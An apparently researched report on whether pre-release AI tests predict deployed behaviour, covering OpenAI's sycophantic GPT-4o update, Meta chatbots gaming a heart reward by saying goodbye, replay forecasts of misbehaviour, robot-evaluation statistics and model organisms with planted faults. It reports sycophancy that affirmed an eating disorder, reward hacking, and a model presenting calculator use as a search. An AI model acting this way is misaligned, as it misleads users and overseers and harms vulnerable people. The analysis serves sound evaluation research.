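After releasing an assistant, a company can check whether its earlier tests were right. Few companies publish results from both before and after a release, and companies choose which results to publish, so the cases below are not a representative sample. They do include two failures that the companies themselves described.

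### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The rollout finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

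The new version was sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that pursue human approval single-mindedly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

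The update combined several changes, including newer data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

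| Check before release | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Live test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured approval and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | Nobody flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers |

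The gap in the offline tests was easy to fix, and OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. The failure of the live test is more worrying because that test used real people and the real product. OpenAI's live tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the company had also trained the model partly on those thumbs ratings. Many simulated benchmarks also judge a model by the same kind of signal it was trained on.

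A larger live test would only have measured approval more precisely. A user told that a bad plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up, and any harm comes later, outside the conversation. Wen and colleagues had already shown in an experiment that training can raise people's approval without making answers more correct. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

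The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call". It now says it will block a launch over qualitative concerns even when live tests look good. That seems sensible, but one correct warning is little evidence of how well testers' impressions predict trouble, since it's unclear from the accounts how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

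A sycophancy test also has to include enough conversations on topics where sycophancy is more common, or it could miss most of the problem. In 2026 Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to results quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

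### Predicting heart reactions at Meta

Other companies have published an offline reward alongside the results of live experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand.

The researchers first checked the reward model against ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. They used it to score each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the change in hearts during live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With ten versions, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so this is good evidence that the reward model could predict hearts for models that hadn't been trained to earn them.

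They then trained three versions with different weights on the heart reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version live on at least a million prompts. The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgements.

| Weight on hearts | Predicted heart score | Live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
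| 0 | 0.0221 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 (+18%) | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 (+33%) | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Both offline gains were accompanied by live gains of roughly the predicted size, and the larger offline gain went with the larger live gain. The published 95% intervals for the live gains run from about 1% to 19% and from 19% to 37%, and each includes the predicted gain. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many.

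The last column shows how the models exploited the reward. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the highest weight sometimes kept saying goodbye to people who were still talking. The reward model correctly predicted more hearts, but some of those hearts may have come from these goodbyes.

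Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. But training a model to collect hearts may not bring more people back. Satisfied users may both give hearts and return, but a model can also get hearts by ending conversations early, without satisfying users. The live test counted hearts, so it doesn't show whether more users returned.

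### Eight releases of a character chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record, from work on the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tested eight successive versions live after the product's public launch in July 2024. Each test lasted seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one.

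The table's reward-model columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's, on prompts from users and from internal testers. Breadth is the average share of the test's time periods in which a person used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all. An asterisk marks a live change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

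| Version | Reward model, user prompts | Reward model, internal prompts | Live breadth | Live depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7%* | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1%* | +3.8%* |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5%* | +18.2%* |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1%* | +19.4%* |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8%* | +11.2%* |
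| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0%* |

The reward model rated the new version higher on user prompts in all eight releases. Both live measures rose in six of those releases, although the paper's introduction gives seven, and both rises were statistically significant in four. Even these figures overstate how well the reward model predicted live results, because V9 and V10 also introduced image generation, and Nie and colleagues attribute much of the gain in breadth to that feature.

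The size of the offline gain only weakly predicted the size of the live gain. Across the eight releases, the reward model's preference on user prompts correlated at about 0.50 with breadth and 0.11 with depth. Leaving out V12 raises the correlation with breadth to about 0.85. Eight points are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern fits over-optimization. Versions with higher reward tended to get more use, except V12, which had the highest reward and brought no gain.

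Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted the reward model, and they recommend keeping the win rate below 65%. They write that V13 to V15 stayed below this limit, but V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. V11 also exceeded the limit and did well. The disagreement between the two sets of prompts is a more promising warning sign, since it was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. A second type of reward model, which compares two replies directly, was used to score only the last four versions. It put V12 at 66.8%, above the 65% limit, and the other three below it, though V14 was close, at 64.0%. Because only one version clearly failed, any of these rules could fit the results by chance.

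Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of held-out comparisons from the latest batch of that data, but on only 57.2% of comparisons from the October batch. In a separate live test, training the chatbot on prompts from users of its latest version instead of older prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

Like OpenAI, Nie and colleagues tried to learn from users' thumb ratings. They found that users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model that predicts thumbs-up favours long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The researchers therefore used predicted ratings only to help choose training examples, not as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

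### Longer conversations and returning users

An older experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters in deployment. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests on the Chai app, whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, typically four, and a reward model picked one. The researchers trained three reward models on different signals from users and tested each for 30 days. Their retention tests put at least 10,000 new users in each group. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

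| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three reward models increased both conversation length and retention, but the one that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The published margins of error for retention are about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first row and the last is fairly clear. Irvine and colleagues normally tested retention only when a reward model had beaten the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, they could have discarded the second reward model without learning that it raised retention twice as much as the first.

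The paper gives no offline forecast of retention and reports no exploitation of the reward. Retention takes more time and resources to measure than conversation length and is probably closer to what users want, but compulsive use still registers as success. An app whose characters act as friends could keep people coming back without benefiting them.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

A live test exposes real users to the new model. Developers can avoid this by replaying old conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did at OpenAI (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Unlike a test with simulated users, a replay starts from messages that real people wrote.

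1. The researchers sample recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automatic audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A language model checks each reply for known kinds, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
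5. After release, the same checks run on real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

They applied replay to releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The usual alternative at OpenAI is a set of challenging prompts, real requests that made earlier models misbehave. For nine kinds of forbidden content, they could compare how well each method predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremist content, which the prompts never elicited from any of the models.

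Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table gives four examples for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, after release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2.

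Across three releases, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model worked about as well overall. Replay beat that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with no significant advantage on average. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

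Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly, which makes the evidence more credible, but the forecasts filed before the release of GPT-5.4 did not significantly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The researchers then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. These did much better (p = 0.006). When the researchers corrected errors they found later, the result weakened (p = 0.047). They disclose all of this and don't treat the final figure as confirmation.

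Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a replay more realistic but can't control what users ask. Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to identify as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

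Replay might have helped with the GPT-4o update by showing OpenAI how the new model responded in thousands of real personal conversations. But OpenAI's live test already included real conversations and lacked a measure of sycophancy. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour could fill such a gap, though the only evidence for it so far is one audit, run afterwards, that found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. A replay also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how weeks of flattery affect someone. Nor can the method measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

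OpenAI looks for problems in past conversations by using language models to find those in which the user's mood got worse and check whether ChatGPT caused it. The company explicitly doesn't train its models to improve users' mood. This use of user feedback is safer than the thumbs reward because a misleading signal wastes reviewers' time but doesn't affect the model's training.

Outside researchers can replay only public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

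OpenAI has since included replay results in its reports on new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI first published the card on the day it released the model, before it could compare that result with public use.

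## Checking a simulated result against a small real study, and weighing it

A small real study can test a simulated result directly if both measure the same thing. Many studies that moved from simulation to people or robots don't allow a direct test, so a team should plan the comparison before collecting any labels.

### Planning the comparison

Suppose a team has two methods of teaching a robot arm to hand cups to people. In simulation, method A succeeds in 80% of trials and method B in 65%. The team could check this result in six steps.

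1. Name the decision. The team may want to know which method to develop further, or whether the arm is ready for a care home. It should also write down what result would change its mind. If it would drop A only for a method that is 10 points better, the study needs to detect a difference of 10 points but not one of 2.
2. Choose ranking or level as the target. Picking a method requires only the right order, while releasing a product requires the real success rate.
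3. Run several methods under both conditions. With only two, the order can easily match by chance. At least one should be a method that did badly in simulation, because otherwise the study can't reveal whether the simulation rejects good methods. A null reward belongs in both conditions too.
4. Match the people and tasks. The human and simulated teachers should label the same tasks, with the same number of labels, the same labelling schedule and the same length of training. Each person should teach with every method, in random order, since people differ and get tired. They should also resemble the intended users.
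5. Fix the analysis in advance. This covers the main score, the number of participants, the rule for excluding people and the choice of which version of each policy to test. A team that chose whom to exclude after seeing the results could change the winner.
6. Score success in two ways. The task reward shows whether the method recovered the benchmark's goal. People who don't know which method they are watching should also compare the final policies, because they may want something the task reward doesn't measure. If the two scores disagree, someone should watch the recordings. Where a correct answer exists, the team should check that as well, since approval can rise while correctness stays the same.

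### Careful trials on a physical robot

Robot experiments need a careful definition of "success". In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, then hesitated over the table and tipped the cup over while putting it down. Of the three co-authors watching, two called this a failure and one a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed criterion beforehand and having someone other than its writer apply it, which exposes ambiguous wording.

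*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. It found that 98 state a success criterion, but no two state the same one, and only 70 report how many trials their success rates are based on.

Starting positions can affect success rates more than the choice of policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times each from five starting positions, and they succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. The first policy succeeded in all 15 runs from three of the positions but in only 3 of 10 from the other two. As with Gläßer and colleagues' doors and drawers, testing the two policies from different positions could have made one look much better than the other when it wasn't.

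Repeating runs from matched positions also helps detect changes in the lab. After the lab was reorganised, the first policy failed all eight runs from four positions where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. If nothing had changed, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times. A team that had tested one method before the reorganisation and another after it would have mistaken the effect of the change for a difference between the methods.

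To prevent this, Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise alternating between policies within one session. Like Yakefu and colleagues, they recommend matching each scene to an image and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. They also advise against letting the people who demonstrated the task evaluate the policies. For a learned reward, the same rule makes sense for the people who gave the labels, since they may overlook the same faults when evaluating that they overlooked when labeling.

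They also recommend a checklist of smaller goals. In a pancake-serving task, one policy completed the task in only 4 of 23 runs but flipped the pancake every time. In another task, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. When the first policy failed, it was usually because it couldn't grasp or hold the bar. The second picked up the bar every time but didn't put it on the tray in six runs. Filling in the same checklist for the simulated runs would show whether the simulation predicts both how a policy fails and how often.

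### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A team with 60 real trials and thousands of simulated ones can use both to estimate a real success rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a statistical method for this. The team runs n scenes both on the robot and in the simulator, and N more scenes only in the simulator. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

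where Y is a real score, f is the simulated score for the same scene, and f̃ is a simulated score for one of the extra scenes. The first term is the simulated average and the second is the average paired difference. If a policy succeeds in 70% of the extra simulated scenes, and its real scores are on average 15 points below its simulated scores in the paired scenes, the estimate is 55%.

A simulator that is always too generous by the same amount therefore does no harm. What matters is how much the paired differences vary, as the variance of the estimate shows:

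$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

Adding simulated scenes reduces the first part of the variance, but reducing the second part takes more real trials or a better simulator. Real trials alone would give a variance of σ_Y²/n, so the simulator helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) built a version for robots called SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Two policies were tested on picking up the objects and putting them on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for a successful grasp. The table shows the results with 60 paired tests. Each test of the diffusion policy averages five attempts with one object.

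| Policy | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired differences | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, the policy nearly always succeeded on the real robot, which left little variation in the real scores for the simulator to predict. The paired differences varied twice as much as the real scores, so adding the simulated results made the estimate less precise.

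The savings in the first two rows are smaller than the variances suggest. With unlimited simulation, a fall in variance from 0.104 to 0.054 should save nearly half of the real tests. One likely reason is that SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for any number of tests, so they have to allow for paired differences anywhere from −1 to 1, while real scores only range from 0 to 1.

The method also assumes that the extra simulated scenes are of the same kind as the real ones, but Badithela and colleagues took their extra objects from a different collection. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.82 on copies of the real objects from the four starting positions, but 0.77 on the extra objects. The lower score pulls the combined estimate down to about 0.78, although the real tests averaged 0.825. The difference between the two sets of objects may be chance, or the extra objects may be harder to pick up.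 If they are harder, the paired tests can't correct the error, because nobody tried the extra objects on the real robot.

### Giving the simulator the right weight

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight for the simulated scores. A weight of 0 ignores them and a weight of 1 gives the estimate above. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance with the best possible weight:

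$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores in the paired scenes. If N is much larger than n, the number of real trials needed falls to 1 − ρ² times the usual number. A correlation of 0.9 reduces 100 real trials to 19, one of 0.7 to 51, and one of 0.5 only to 75. These reductions require many extra simulated scenes. With just four for each real scene, a correlation of 0.9 reduces 100 real trials to 35.

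The best weight depends on the correlation ρ, which the team has to estimate from the same few real trials. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the claim in *PPI++* that its estimate is never worse than using the real data alone is true only for large samples. With n real trials, normally distributed scores and unlimited simulation, the tuned weight helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for 10 trials and 0.24 for 20.

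Mani and colleagues also found that the confidence interval tends to be too narrow when the same trials are used to choose the weight and calculate the interval. A team can remove this bias by choosing the weight on one half of the trials, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results, but this raises the thresholds to 0.58 and 0.35. A weight fixed in advance, perhaps from an earlier study of a similar policy, avoids both problems but may not be the best one.

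### The correlation that saves trials

The correlation in these formulas is across trials of one policy. Papers on simulators usually report a correlation across policies, which compares their average scores. That correlation can be high even when the correlation across trials is close to zero. In the last row of the SureSim table, π0's simulated average of 0.93 was close to its real average of 0.98, but the simulated results didn't predict which objects π0 would mishandle. A published correlation of 0.9 across policies therefore doesn't justify expecting a fivefold saving.

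Even with a perfect simulator, chance limits the correlation between simulated and real results across trials. Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of success in half of the scenes and a 20% chance in the rest. One real run and one simulated run of the same scene then have a correlation of only 0.36, which reduces the number of real trials needed by 13%. Averaging many simulated runs of each scene raises the correlation to 0.6 and the reduction to 36%. Badithela and colleagues similarly averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly shifted positions for each real attempt, and used the same random seed in both settings.

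Comparing two methods requires a different correlation. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, notes that recent ways of combining real and simulated trials don't address comparisons. The paired formula from Chen, Guo and Li can be used for this. For each scene, a team subtracts method B's score from method A's, once with real scores and once with simulated ones, and uses the correlation between the two sets of differences as ρ. A simulator that captures only which scenes are hard can help estimate each method's success rate, but it is little help in showing which method is better.

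When people are the teachers, each person counts as one observation, however many labels they give. Suppose method A is really 10 points better than B on average, and the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{10^2} \approx 32 \text{ people}$$

If simulated runs predicted each person's difference with a correlation of 0.5, 24 people would be enough. But a standard simulated teacher gives the same answers regardless of which person it represents, so it can't predict that A will suit one person and B another. To recruit far fewer participants, a team would need simulated teachers fitted to individuals, for example to how often each person calls a tie. For now, prediction-powered inference is more useful for testing a finished policy on a robot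 than for reducing the number of human teachers.

### How far a pass or a failure should move a forecast

Often there is no time or money for a real study, and a reader has only the toy result. Bayes' rule shows how much to conclude from it. Let a be the chance that a method which will work with people passes the toy test, and b the chance that a method which will fail with people passes it anyway. Starting from even odds,

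$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad P(\text{works} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

If a is 90% and b is 60%, a pass raises the chance that the method works from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. The table shows three other cases. All the rates are invented for illustration, since measuring them would require testing dozens of methods both on toy tasks and with people.

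| Test | Working methods that pass (a) | Failing methods that pass (b) | Chance it works after a pass | Chance it works after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary toy test | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Toy test that also rejects some good methods | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| Toy test with a null-reward control and varied teachers | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Test made harder than real use | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

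The third row shows that the earlier checks are worth doing because they make a bad method less likely to pass, so a pass is much better evidence that the method is good.

Selective reporting weakens the evidence from toy tests. If a team runs three independent, ordinary toy tests and reports only a success, a bad method has a 94% chance of passing at least one. The reported pass therefore raises the chance that the method works to only about 52%. Three passes on similar tasks may also be little better evidence than one, because a method can exploit the same weakness in all of them.

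### Do toy failures count for more than toy successes?

Researchers often treat a failure on a toy task as stronger evidence than a success. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a very simple environment is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. They also warn that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

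The formula shows when this is right. A pass multiplies the odds that the method works by a/b, and a failure divides them by (1 − b)/(1 − a). If good methods pass more often than bad ones (a > b), a failure moves the odds further than a pass exactly when b is closer to 50% than a is. An easy test meets this condition if nearly all good methods pass it but not nearly all bad ones do. The hard test in the last row doesn't meet it, so a pass on that test is stronger evidence than a failure.

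The rule is weakest where people teach better than the simulated teacher, as they did with the four-legged Ant. *CRED*'s navigation task and An and colleagues' CQL version are similar cases. None of these methods failed outright in simulation, but a strict pass mark could have eliminated them. If enough good methods fail the simulated test this way, it becomes more like the test in the second row of the table, where neither passing nor failing is much evidence.

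A method may also fail because its settings are poorly tuned. Leike and colleagues found that standard algorithms needed considerable tuning just to earn the visible reward in their small grids. Before rejecting a method, it helps to ask whether the toy task was easier than real use in the respect that caused the failure. Error-free labels are usually easier to learn from than messy ones, but a method that failed because the simulated teacher never rates two options as equal, or gives no credit for partial progress, may do better with people.

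Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show how both outcomes can mislead. They converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to language models without stating the goal. Each environment has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one environment, the agent shouldn't avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the highest possible hidden score there, but its reasoning showed that it walked onto the tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

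The failures were ambiguous too. In a boat race, the instruction-following version of the same model had a hidden score of −9.1. When told to complete laps, it scored 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that the reasoning version reached without that instruction. Much of the original failure therefore came from not knowing the task. Reading what the agent did and why, as Çağatan and Zhao did, takes little effort on a toy task and can reveal both kinds of mistake.

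### The dispute over toy tasks in alignment research

Researchers who want AI systems to do what people intend disagree about how much of their work should use toy tasks. The argument for toy tasks is that researchers can control them. Leike and colleagues built grids of at most ten by ten squares, which make learning simple and leave few other explanations for a result. In four environments, both algorithms tested earned a high visible reward but did badly on the hidden score. In one, the agents changed how some tomatoes appeared to them instead of watering them. The cause is clear because the designers knew both scores exactly.

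This suite doesn't test reward learning, though. Leike and colleagues left it out because it was harder to express as a gridworld, but they suggested it as a possible solution to several of the problems they included. They thought existing methods would first have to handle larger and more varied problems with less feedback.

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) argues for more work with large models, real people and tasks that are hard to specify, such as giving medical advice. Her main reason is that researchers should practise what they will eventually need to do well. Results may depend on who the judges are, how much training they get and how researchers word the questions, and a gridworld with a programmed teacher involves none of these factors. She also thinks methods that work at scale are more likely to keep working on stronger systems.

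One reader of the post thought it overlooked the value of building toy models to understand a problem. Another objected that a project that judges its success entirely by human feedback will produce systems that look good to people without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem.

The second objection is more serious for reward learning because it applies to the real study as well as the simulated one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) treats some of the method's problems as fundamental, so better engineering alone wouldn't remove them. For example, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in a test with real users because the test measured their approval.

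Cotra's proposed "sandwiching" experiment partly answers this. People who know less than the model about a subject, such as medicine, train it with whatever help the researchers can devise. Experts who took no part in the training then judge the result. Few of the simulated benchmarks separate the teacher from the judge in this way. The method works only while some people still know more than the model, which is no longer a safe assumption in a growing number of subjects.

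A similar argument now concerns "model organisms", language models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can test ways of finding or fixing it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares 54 of them, made from two small models with seven training techniques. Earlier studies had found the hidden behaviour easy to detect. It was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed the faulty examples into the model's training than when they used the standard, less realistic method of adding them afterwards. Detection had therefore been easy partly because of how researchers had built the test. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* adds that training a model to have a fault can damage it in unrelated ways, which makes it less like a model that anyone would release.

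The blog post *Three types of model organism* accepts that a model organism can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. It argues, however, that if researchers have good reason to think they have made the problem strictly harder than the real one, a technique that succeeds on it should also succeed in practice. This is the case in the last row of the table, but the claim that the problem is strictly harder is difficult to justify. For instance, a simulated teacher that makes many random mistakes may still be easier to learn from than a person with a consistent bias.

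In recent experiments by AI companies, only some results carried over beyond the original tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of training a model on documents about badly behaved AI systems. The model behaved worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and didn't appear in more realistic tests. Anthropic had AI systems develop fixes for ten well-understood alignment failures, using benchmarks to measure progress. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the systems had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

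Anthropic's result is good evidence that improvements on a benchmark can carry over to other tests, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure. It is weaker evidence about deployment, because a new benchmark and an audit are still tests that developers designed, and all of these tests could fail to detect a fault that nobody has thought to measure.
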